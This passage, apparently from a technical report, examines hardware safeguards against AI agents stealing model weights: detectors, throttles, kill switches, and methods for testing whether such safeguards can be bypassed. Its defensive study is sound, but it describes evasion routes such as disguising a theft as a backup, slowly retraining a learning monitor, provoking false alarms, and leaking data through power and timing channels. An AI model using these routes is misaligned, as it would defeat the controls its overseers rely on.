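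A capable monitor can also examine more than messages. Mickens and colleagues list four methods that Guillotine could support. Input shielding looks for suspicious prompts, and output sanitization removes harmful material from answers. Both need only the messages to and from the model. Activation steering changes the model's internal calculations as it forms an answer, and circuit breaking interrupts those calculations if they enter a dangerous area. These two need access to the model's internal state. Mickens and colleagues consider today's methods of interpreting that state fragile, so access doesn't guarantee a high *d*.

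Such monitoring can take a lot of computing power. A language model's work per token grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. A classifier with 7 billion parameters that read everything a 70-billion-parameter model wrote would therefore need about 10 percent as much computing as the model. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor would have about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power. By the same rough measure, it could keep pace with a classifier of this size:

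> 70 billion ÷ 192 ≈ 365 million parameters

A classifier that small could recognize some familiar attacks but would probably do poorly on the database example. Better evidence can partly make up for limited computing power. Petrie and Aarne point out that a chip's power use is hard to falsify without altering the hardware. If the monitor compares power use with network traffic and other independent measurements, an attacker has to falsify all the measurements consistently.

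Simple limits also stop useful work. A cap low enough to prevent the theft of a large model would also prevent its owner from copying it to another data center. Cutting the power halts every customer's work on the machine. Ma and Forzani note that a full-chip shutdown also creates a single point of failure. A monitor that can distinguish a backup from a theft lets the owner avoid these problems.

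But a capable monitor is harder to verify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns that as developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system. Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted activity, because this depends on how operators configure it and how well it recognizes problems.

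Measuring *d* is also difficult if the monitored model can recognize a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Similarly, if a model attempts only clumsy attacks while a monitor is being tested, the monitor may score well and then miss subtler attacks later. A rate cap is less vulnerable to this problem because it stays the same whether or not the model recognizes a test.

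### Putting the detector elsewhere

Designers often combine the two approaches by running a capable detector on one machine and giving a small piece of hardware the power to act. Ma and Forzani write that detection and enforcement "can be naturally decoupled", provided that the trigger's path stays within the same trust domain as the throttle. This means the trigger signal must be as hard for an adversary to interfere with as the throttle circuit.

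NVIDIA offers a version of this arrangement. Its BlueField cards send security data to GPU systems, where AI models analyze it, and the results can change the policies the cards enforce. A BlueField-4 can do much more than apply a few rules, but GPUs are far better suited to running large classifiers on the traffic of many agents.

Existing chips may have room for a small enforcement point. Petrie and Aarne report that each Nvidia GPU has an estimated 10 to 40 small processors for tasks such as security and chip management, and that their security logic appears to be formally verified. But the designs are mostly proprietary, so outside auditors would struggle to check new firmware on them. A server's management module would be easier to replace, but it isn't on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

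An agent can still deceive a detector that is separate from the enforcement point. If the agent disguises a theft as a backup and the detector misclassifies it, even non-bypassable hardware will let the theft through. A digital signature on the detector's order proves that the order came from the detector, but not that the detector was right.

Nvidia says its security system learns continuously. If such a system learned what was normal from the agents it watched, an agent might gradually change its habits until a theft looked routine. An agent could also set off false alarms until the operators made the detector less sensitive.

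The arrangement also depends on two links, one carrying observations to the detector and one carrying its commands back. If an agent blocks the command to Forzani's kill switch, *e* falls to zero and the chip keeps running. Guillotine handles a cut link better because it takes the machine offline when the regular signal between the supervisor and the control console stops.

A break in the link that carries observations is easier to overlook, because a detector that receives no data finds nothing to flag. The enforcement point could require regular approvals, like the licenses for Petrie's off-switch, which the detector would issue only after receiving fresh data. The system would then fail closed if either link broke, so accidental faults would also interrupt legitimate use.

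A fixed limit in the hardware can reduce the damage if the detector is slow or wrong. Suppose a detector takes an hour to notice that an agent is copying a terabyte of model weights. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the whole copy would leave in about 13 minutes. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, the agent could send only this much before the alarm:

> 10⁷ bits per second × 3,600 seconds ÷ 8 = 4.5 gigabytes

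That is less than half a percent of the weights. The detector must not be able to lift the cap by itself, or an agent that deceived it could remove both protections at once. The owner would also need another way to approve large transfers, such as a physical switch that two employees have to operate.

### The cases compared

The earlier cases differ greatly in both computing power and the adversary they assume:

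| Safeguard | Adversary assumed | Effects covered | Computing power | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-20 interlocks | Faults and mistakes, with no deliberate attacker | Firing an unsafe beam | None in the protective circuits | A real software bug blew fuses but exposed no patient |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Card owners with a financial motive | Full-speed Ethereum mining | A driver on the owner's computer, with signature checks on the card | Owners bypassed it |
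| Princeton kill switch and throttle | An agent that controls the host, or a person who can't alter the chip | Computing speed on one GPU | Small circuits; the detector is elsewhere | Circuit-level tests of the switch; simulations of the throttles |
| Guillotine | A deployed model trying to escape | The model's inputs, outputs and power | Separate processor cores and an unspecified detector | A design without a prototype |
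| Nvidia Sentry | An agent that has taken over the host | Access to the model, network and storage | 64 cores, with GPUs for further analysis | A product, with performance claims from Nvidia |
| FlexHEG | An owner with physical access, possibly a government | How the owner uses AI chips | About 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU | An engineering study and a prototype that measures power use |
| Network taps | A data-center owner, possibly a government | Hidden or undeclared use, which taps record but don't block | Hashing circuits in the tap; GPUs in a separate facility | Early physical prototypes and a simulation |

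The network tap prototypes came from Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. These prototypes don't test the complete system Cankaya proposes. Cankaya hopes critics will improve that design on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

The Therac-20's circuits worked without any computing power. A more powerful detector would have done little to help Nvidia's mining limiter, because the limiter's weakness was enforcement.

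## How a claim of non-bypassability can be tested

Most of the safeguards in that table exist only as designs, or as products that only their makers have measured. Testing whether they can be bypassed is difficult. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the manual that laboratories follow when evaluating security products under an international standard, warns that the absence of functionality is harder to check than its presence. A tester can watch a guard block a message, but showing that no message can avoid the guard requires combining several kinds of evidence, each of which has gaps.

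### A statement that could be false

Nobody can test "this safeguard is non-bypassable" until the claim names an adversary, the adversary's rights, an effect and a check. Take an invented AI server whose guard runs on a DPU. Its maker might claim:

> Software that controls the server's main processor and GPUs, but has no physical access, cannot send data out of the building unless the guard has approved that data.

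This claim is useful because a single counterexample would refute it. Small changes in wording can weaken it. If it ended with "unless the guard has approved a message", it would still hold for a guard that approved a greeting and then let the software swap in a password. The maker also has to specify the firmware version, settings and cabling, because a result for one arrangement may not hold for another. Under Common Criteria, evaluators confirm that the product they test is configured as described in the security target, the document that sets out the claim.

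The claim should also cover side channels, which leak information without sending anything that looks like a message. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC) for smart cards, and similar devices* (2021), which is guidance for evaluating security chips, counts side channels as bypasses because they leak what the check is meant to keep secret. It otherwise uses "bypass" only for attackers with only logical access, and treats physical interference as tampering.

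This matters for the Princeton kill switch, whose chip stores the key that creates valid triggers. An attacker who inferred the key from the chip's power use could lift the restriction without touching the circuit. The attacker might not need a laboratory, because Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track power consumption and are accessible through firmware interfaces, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The counters may well be too coarse to reveal a key, but a tester would have to check this.

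### Listing every path

The cheapest test is an inventory. The tester lists every connection that the adversary's software can influence, follows each one to its end, and asks whether it passes the guard. For the invented server, the list might look like this:

| Route | Where it ends | Does it pass the guard? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor → DPU | Internet | Yes |
| GPU → DPU | Internet | Only if the DPU doesn't forward GPU traffic around the guard program to save time |
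| Processor → management controller → the controller's own port | Technicians' network | No |
| GPU → direct link → GPUs in the next server → that server's network card | Internet | No |
| Processor → DPU's update function | The guard's own rules | It could change the guard |
| Processor or GPU → power draw → power meter | An outside company's dashboard | No |
| Processor → local drive → technician who replaces the drive | Outside the building | No |

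Four of the seven routes bypass the guard, and two more need further checking. The owner can put the controller's port behind the guard, install an equally strict guard on the next server, and destroy old drives on site.

The power meter is an easily overlooked way to leak data. A program can make the server draw more power for a "1" and less for a "0". If the meter takes one reading a second and the dashboard shows each reading, the channel carries one bit per second, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in just over four minutes. If the dashboard showed only hourly averages, the channel would be far slower, and the owner could then restate the claim with a maximum rate, as with the network taps.

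Common Criteria similarly requires developers to account for every available interface. For each one, they must either explain why it has nothing to do with the protected resource or show that it goes through the check. The manual gives the example of a system that checks every ordinary command to open, read or write a file but also runs batch jobs. Batch jobs can access files, so the developer has to show that they invoke the same check. For a command that only displays the time of day, the developer just has to argue that it can't access files.

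An inventory contains only the paths someone thought of, but evaluators can look for clues to others. For example, if a function returns a "disk full" error but its description never mentions a disk, the description is probably incomplete. For a server, evaluators can compare the maker's drawing with the parts list, the devices the operating system detects, and the cables in the actual machine. A device that appears in only one of these needs an explanation.

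Two people can also draw up the list separately. Suppose one finds 12 paths and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. If both were equally likely to find any path, and worked independently, a standard estimate of the total would be:

> 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together they have found 14 paths, so about one is probably missing. This estimate is likely too low, because a path that is hard for one person to notice is usually hard for the other.

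A safeguard inside a larger chip, like the Princeton throttle, needs a list of what it shares with the rest of the chip. The Joint Interpretation Library distinguishes three power arrangements: the secure part has its own external supply, it has its own supply but it and the rest of the chip can influence each other, or the two share a supply. Developers also have to say whether the two share a clock. If a GPU's firmware could stop the clock that drives the throttle, software might freeze the throttle at its mildest setting without sending it a command.

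### What a proof covers

An inventory can show that all traffic enters the guard, but not that the guard checks all of it. For a small circuit, engineers can prove this. Suppose the guard has a signal called *send*, which is on whenever data leaves, and a signal called *approved*, which is on when the check has succeeded. The simplest circuit-level property is:

> at every clock cycle, if *send* is on, then *approved* is on

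Simulation can find ways to bypass a safeguard but can rarely show that none exist. A circuit with 80 flip-flops has 2⁸⁰ possible states, and a simulator visiting a million new ones per second would need about 38 billion years to visit them all. Formal verification tools avoid this by analyzing large sets of states at once, much as an algebraic proof covers every number without trying each one. If the safeguard can be bypassed, the tool usually produces a sequence of inputs that bypasses it, which an engineer can replay.

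The proof rules out only the bypasses that the property forbids. The property above would still hold if a guard approved one message, left *approved* on, and let the next message through unchecked. A better version requires that the data leaving on each cycle is the same data that the check approved. Common Criteria lists the delay between a check and the use of its result among the common ways to bypass a safeguard.

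A guard can block every forbidden message and still leak information through its timing. Suppose it takes 10 clock cycles to reject a message that begins with 0 and 20 to reject one that begins with 1. The next permitted message leaves 10 cycles later if the rejected message began with 1, so someone outside can learn one bit from each rejection. An agent that provoked 100,000 rejections a second could leak up to 100 kilobits per second this way.

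To catch this, engineers use an information-flow property, which compares two runs of the same circuit. Both runs receive the same permitted messages at the same times, but the forbidden messages contain different secrets:

> for any secrets *x* and *y*, output(permitted messages, *x*) = output(permitted messages, *y*) at every clock cycle

In the example, the outputs differ in timing, so the property fails. Making every rejection take 20 cycles would remove the difference. Information-flow proofs are harder to set up than proofs about a single run, partly because the engineer must specify exactly which information may leave. The guard must let some information out to be useful, but a careless exception can permit the leak the proof was meant to rule out.

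Both kinds of proof concern a mathematical model of the circuit, usually derived from the design code. The model leaves out voltage, heat and wear, so a glitch in the power supply can flip a stored bit that never flips in the model. Other tools then turn the code into logic gates and a physical layout, and a factory turns the layout into chips. The proof applies to the finished chip only if none of these steps introduces an error or a hidden circuit, just as the seL4 proofs hold only if the hardware is correct.

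### Finding altered chips

Ordinary testing is poor at finding deliberate alterations. A saboteur can add a circuit that does nothing until a particular 64-bit value arrives and then turns the guard off. A tester trying a billion values a second would need up to 585 years to find the right one.

Inspectors can instead photograph a chip's layers, which usually destroys the chip, and compare the images with the code that describes its design. This comparison is an unsolved problem for large, complex chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a paper written mainly by researchers at the think tank RAND. Comparing chips with each other is easier, but it reveals only differences between them, so it would miss a circuit that the factory had added to every chip.

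An imperfect scan also increases the number of chips that inspectors need. In the FlexHEG example, 300 perfect scans had about a 95 percent chance of finding an alteration present in 1 percent of chips. If each scan noticed the alteration only half the time, the same confidence would take about 600 scans:

> (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Inspectors should also choose their sample after delivery, from the stock the data center will use. A manufacturer that knew in advance which chips inspectors would scan could tamper only with the others.

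### Trials on a hostile host

Because trials use the real machine, they can reveal errors that the drawing and the proof both missed. To test the claim that the invented server's guard can't be bypassed, the testers first act as the adversary, giving their own software full control of the processor and GPUs, including the right to replace the operating system and drivers. The software then tries to send out something harmless but unmistakable, such as a file containing a long random number. A recorder beyond the guard checks for the number, and the testers compare the result with the guard's log.

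The number can get out in two ways, which the testers should count separately. If the guard examined the file and wrongly approved it, the detector made a mistake. If the file reached the recorder with no matching approval in the log, something bypassed the guard, and the claim of non-bypassability is false. A trial can reveal only the leaks that the testers monitor for, so they would also need a receiver for each route in the inventory, including one to read the number from the power meter.

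The testers next try to make the safeguard fail. They cut the DPU's power, disconnect it from its console, fill its log and flood it with traffic, checking each time whether data still gets out. Common Criteria suggests several such tests, including saturating the queue of security alarms and issuing a second interrupt before the system has acknowledged the first. A guard that fails closed should stop all traffic in every case.

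The testers should test start-up separately. The Joint Interpretation Library requires that no function be available while the parts that protect it are inactive. If the invented server's network connection came up three seconds before its guard, software could send 37.5 gigabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection before the first check. Components can start in a different order each time, so the testers should restart the machine many times.

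Suppose they run 300 random trials and nothing gets past the guard. The largest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, comes from setting the chance of 300 clean trials to 5 percent:

> (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
>
> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If the true bypass rate were above 1 percent, the chance of seeing no bypasses in 300 trials would be less than 5 percent. The upper bound on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so a bound of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 trials without a bypass, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million.

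### An adversary who searches

The 1 percent bound applies to attempts drawn at random in the same way as the trials. Random draws are a reasonable model of a software bug or a cable that occasionally works loose, but a poor model of an agent that is looking for a way to bypass the safeguard.

Network messages carry a port number, which tells the receiving computer which program should get them, and there are 65,536 possible values. Imagine that an engineer once exempted a single port from the guard to fix a fault and never removed the exemption. If each trial picks a port at random, the chance that all 300 miss the open one is:

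> (1 − 1/65,536)³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.5%

The testers would almost certainly report a clean result, and their bound would be correct, since only about one random attempt in 65,000 gets through. But an agent that tried 100 ports a second would find the open one within 11 minutes and could then use it every time. Random trials estimate the average success rate over all routes:

> average = *q*₁*f*₁ + *q*₂*f*₂ + … + *qₙfₙ*

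Here *qᵢ* is how often the testers try route *i*, and *fᵢ* is the chance that an attempt on that route succeeds. An adversary who searches for the weakest route succeeds with a chance equal to the largest *fᵢ*, and no number of random trials puts a useful limit on that chance if the testers rarely or never try that route.

The testers therefore have to search as well. Common Criteria describes much of this work as negative testing, in which evaluators try to disprove the security property, whereas developers' own tests mostly confirm that features work. A red team, which attacks a system with its owner's permission, doesn't measure the probability that the system can be bypassed. If five skilled people with the full design spent two months and found nothing, that is good evidence that the system would resist attackers with similar skill and time. It is much weaker evidence that the system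 would resist a government, or an AI system that can make thousands of attempts in parallel.

Little red-teaming of hardware safeguards for AI has been published. In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which drew on 18 expert interviews, concluded that verification devices on or attached to AI chips would probably remain open to circumvention until research had made substantial progress. This conclusion was an expert judgement about mostly unbuilt systems, not the result of an attack. The paper called for red-teaming by companies and intelligence agencies, or through a public contest.

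A year later, Ansari's survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, covered 20 mechanisms and still found large gaps in the evidence. Software that recognizes AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and processor activity had reached 95 percent accuracy on ten kinds of model, but nobody had systematically tested it against operators who disguised their work. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone. These gaps concern recognition more than bypass. Bypass is the main worry for on-chip metering, but the survey reports that there were no working prototypes to attack.

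Attackers have had more success against similar commercial safeguards. Customers defeated the mining limiter, researchers broke confidential computing with physical attacks in 2025, and Eclypsium altered models on an Nvidia platform in 2026. These cases don't establish a general failure rate, because successful attacks make the news, while teams that fail to get past a device seldom publish anything. Red teams could help correct this bias by reporting their failures, along with the access, budget and time they had.

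### What independent evaluators need

Buyers often want an outside laboratory to look for flaws in a product because its maker has reasons not to look too hard. Under Common Criteria, the developer first explains in writing why nobody can bypass the security functions, and evaluators check that the explanation accounts for every interface. The evaluators then do their own vulnerability analysis, searching for weaknesses and trying to exploit them.

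The vulnerability analysis has five levels. The lowest two assume an attacker with basic abilities, and the highest assumes one with a high "attack potential", a rating that combines the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would take. At the highest level, evaluators must have:

- the security target, with the exact claim and its assumptions
- a specification of every interface
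- the design, and the explanation of how it prevents tampering and bypass
- the implementation itself, such as source code or circuit descriptions
- the instructions for installing and operating the product
- a working product that they can test, and the results of earlier tests
- public information about known weaknesses, plus anything current that the certifying authority can add

An AI company that only let outsiders send messages to a sealed box would offer much less than this. Access to the implementation is probably the hardest item to obtain for an AI chip, because the design is a trade secret. Using a published design for the safeguard, as Petrie and Aarne recommend, would make that access easier to obtain.

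The manual also sorts bypasses into types, which gives evaluators a place to start. Several have close equivalents on an AI server:

| Type of bypass | Possible example on an AI server |
|---|---|
| Using functions in an unexpected order | Sending data before the guard has loaded its rules |
| Using a function for another purpose | Hiding data in the names of websites that the server looks up |
| Exploiting leftovers from development | Reaching the DPU through a forgotten test port |
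| Exploiting the gap between check and use | Swapping a message in shared memory after its approval |
| Inheriting someone else's rights | Crashing a trusted program and issuing commands in its place |
| Reading unprotected copies | Taking model weights from a crash file that the guard doesn't cover |

To look for back doors in software, evaluators can run every documented function while recording which parts of the code execute. They then read any code that never ran, because it is suspicious.

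It is easy to misread what a certificate covers. Evaluators may set aside a weakness if the product's surroundings prevent anyone from exploiting it, for instance because only authorized people can enter the room. That is sensible when a company is guarding against its own AI agents, but not for FlexHEG, where the authorized people may be the attackers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that chips that monitor their users may need unusually reliable protection against tampering, because evading the rules could bring large economic or military advantages. It proposes routine audits against standards written for AI hardware.

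A product built from certified parts is not necessarily certified as a whole. A guard card from one company may pass its evaluation and then be installed in another company's server next to an unguarded port. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2023) summarizes the requirements that the 2022 edition of the standard added for products built from several components. One requires evaluators to confirm that the finished product meets the conditions that the underlying component imposes on it. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 15408-3:2026* (2026) is a newer edition of the part of the standard that contains such requirements.

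### Rules for joining classified networks

Governments already buy devices designed to be the only path between two networks. These devices, called cross-domain solutions, filter what passes between, for example, a secret network and an unclassified one. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes Raise the Bar, the US program for these devices. The program covers all those that protect the government's classified information and those sold for export.

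The program's design rule is RAIN, which stands for redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* says redundancy keeps one failure from compromising the device, and Forcepoint's *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?* interprets the rule as requiring two independent filters for each type of data. Both companies sell these devices, so their pages are better evidence of how the industry interprets the rule than of how well any product follows it.

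Most of the benefit of using two filters comes from their independence. If each filter misses 10 percent of harmful files and their errors are unrelated, a harmful file that has to pass both gets through only 1 percent of the time. If both filters open files with the same flawed library, one file can exploit the flaw to get past both, and the second filter adds almost nothing. The same would apply to two AI classifiers trained on similar data. The calculation also assumes that every file goes through both filters, which is why the rule requires the filters to be always invoked and non-bypassable.

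*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department presentation (Adam, 2024), describes how the government tests these devices. A full laboratory assessment covers every feature, including those the customer doesn't plan to use, which matters because an unused feature can still give an attacker a way in. A separate assessment, done where the device will operate or where technicians configure it, can find wrong settings that weren't present in the laboratory. Only devices on an approved list may connect to the department's classified networks.

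Developing and approving a device takes time. The US Air Force Research Laboratory reports in *X-ARBITOR* that its own device went through months of laboratory assessment before joining the list. Adam estimated that building a new device takes two to five years or more and costs millions of dollars. If an AI company changes its servers every year or two, the hardware under its safeguard could be obsolete by the time the safeguard is approved.

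The American program would also be a poor fit for a treaty. NSA keeps its library of standards on Intelink, a government network, so a foreign party would have to take much of the test on trust. The Common Criteria manual is public, but the 12 governments that contributed to it don't include China's. The United States and China would need one or two laboratories whose findings both countries would accept.

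### Checks in service

A successful test result applies only to the machine as it was when tested. Someone may later update the firmware, move a cable or open the case, and each of these changes requires a different check.

Attestation, in which a device signs a statement about the firmware it is running, can reveal a change of firmware. The statement should include the device's operating mode and a single-use number from the inspector, so that an old statement can't be reused. The Joint Interpretation Library describes secure chips that load part of their code from external memory and, if that code is damaged, start in a "degraded mode" with fewer functions. A guard in such a mode could be running genuine firmware without checking anything.

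Inspectors have to check cables and cases by looking at them. They can compare the machine with the path inventory, preferably on unannounced visits. If they come every 30 days, an extra cable could remain in use for up to a month. An automatic test that tries to send a harmless marked file every hour would catch some changes sooner, but only on the routes it tests.

Enclosures need a separate test. Ansari argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments should, like nuclear inspectors, aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, because nobody can promise hardware that resists every attack. The claim to test is then that nobody can open the enclosure without leaving a sign that an inspector would notice. Researchers could give inspectors 50 enclosures that skilled attackers had opened and resealed, mixed with 50 untouched ones, without telling them which were which.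 If the inspectors identified all 50 opened enclosures, the 95 percent upper bound on their miss rate would be about 6 percent for attackers who used the same techniques. The untouched enclosures would show how often inspectors raise false alarms.

People are another source of evidence, and perhaps the best one for a path that no drawing shows, because an engineer who helped install a hidden connection knows where it is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but their value depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

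Firmware updates force a choice between speed and certainty in testing. Adam stressed that a cross-domain device needs regular patches for as long as it is in use. The US program therefore has two shorter tests for changes, one covering everything new since the last assessment and the other covering only repairs, and it requires approval to be renewed yearly. Testing only the changed part is riskier for non-bypassability than for most properties, because an update to one component can open a route through another. At a minimum, the owner should revise the path inventory and repeat the marked trials after every update. Nvidia could have run a similar check in 2021 by mining Ethereum for a few minutes on an RTX 3060 before releasing the driver that lacked part of the limiter.

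Even a short test can take too long if an agent could already exploit a flaw in the guard, because the flaw would remain open during testing. Installing the patch untested, however, might open a new one. The owner can avoid both risks by disconnecting the server until the test is finished, but the server would do no work in the meantime. Putting more of the safeguard in fixed circuits would make this dilemma rarer, since there would be less firmware to patch, but a flaw in a fixed circuit may remain until someone replaces the chip.
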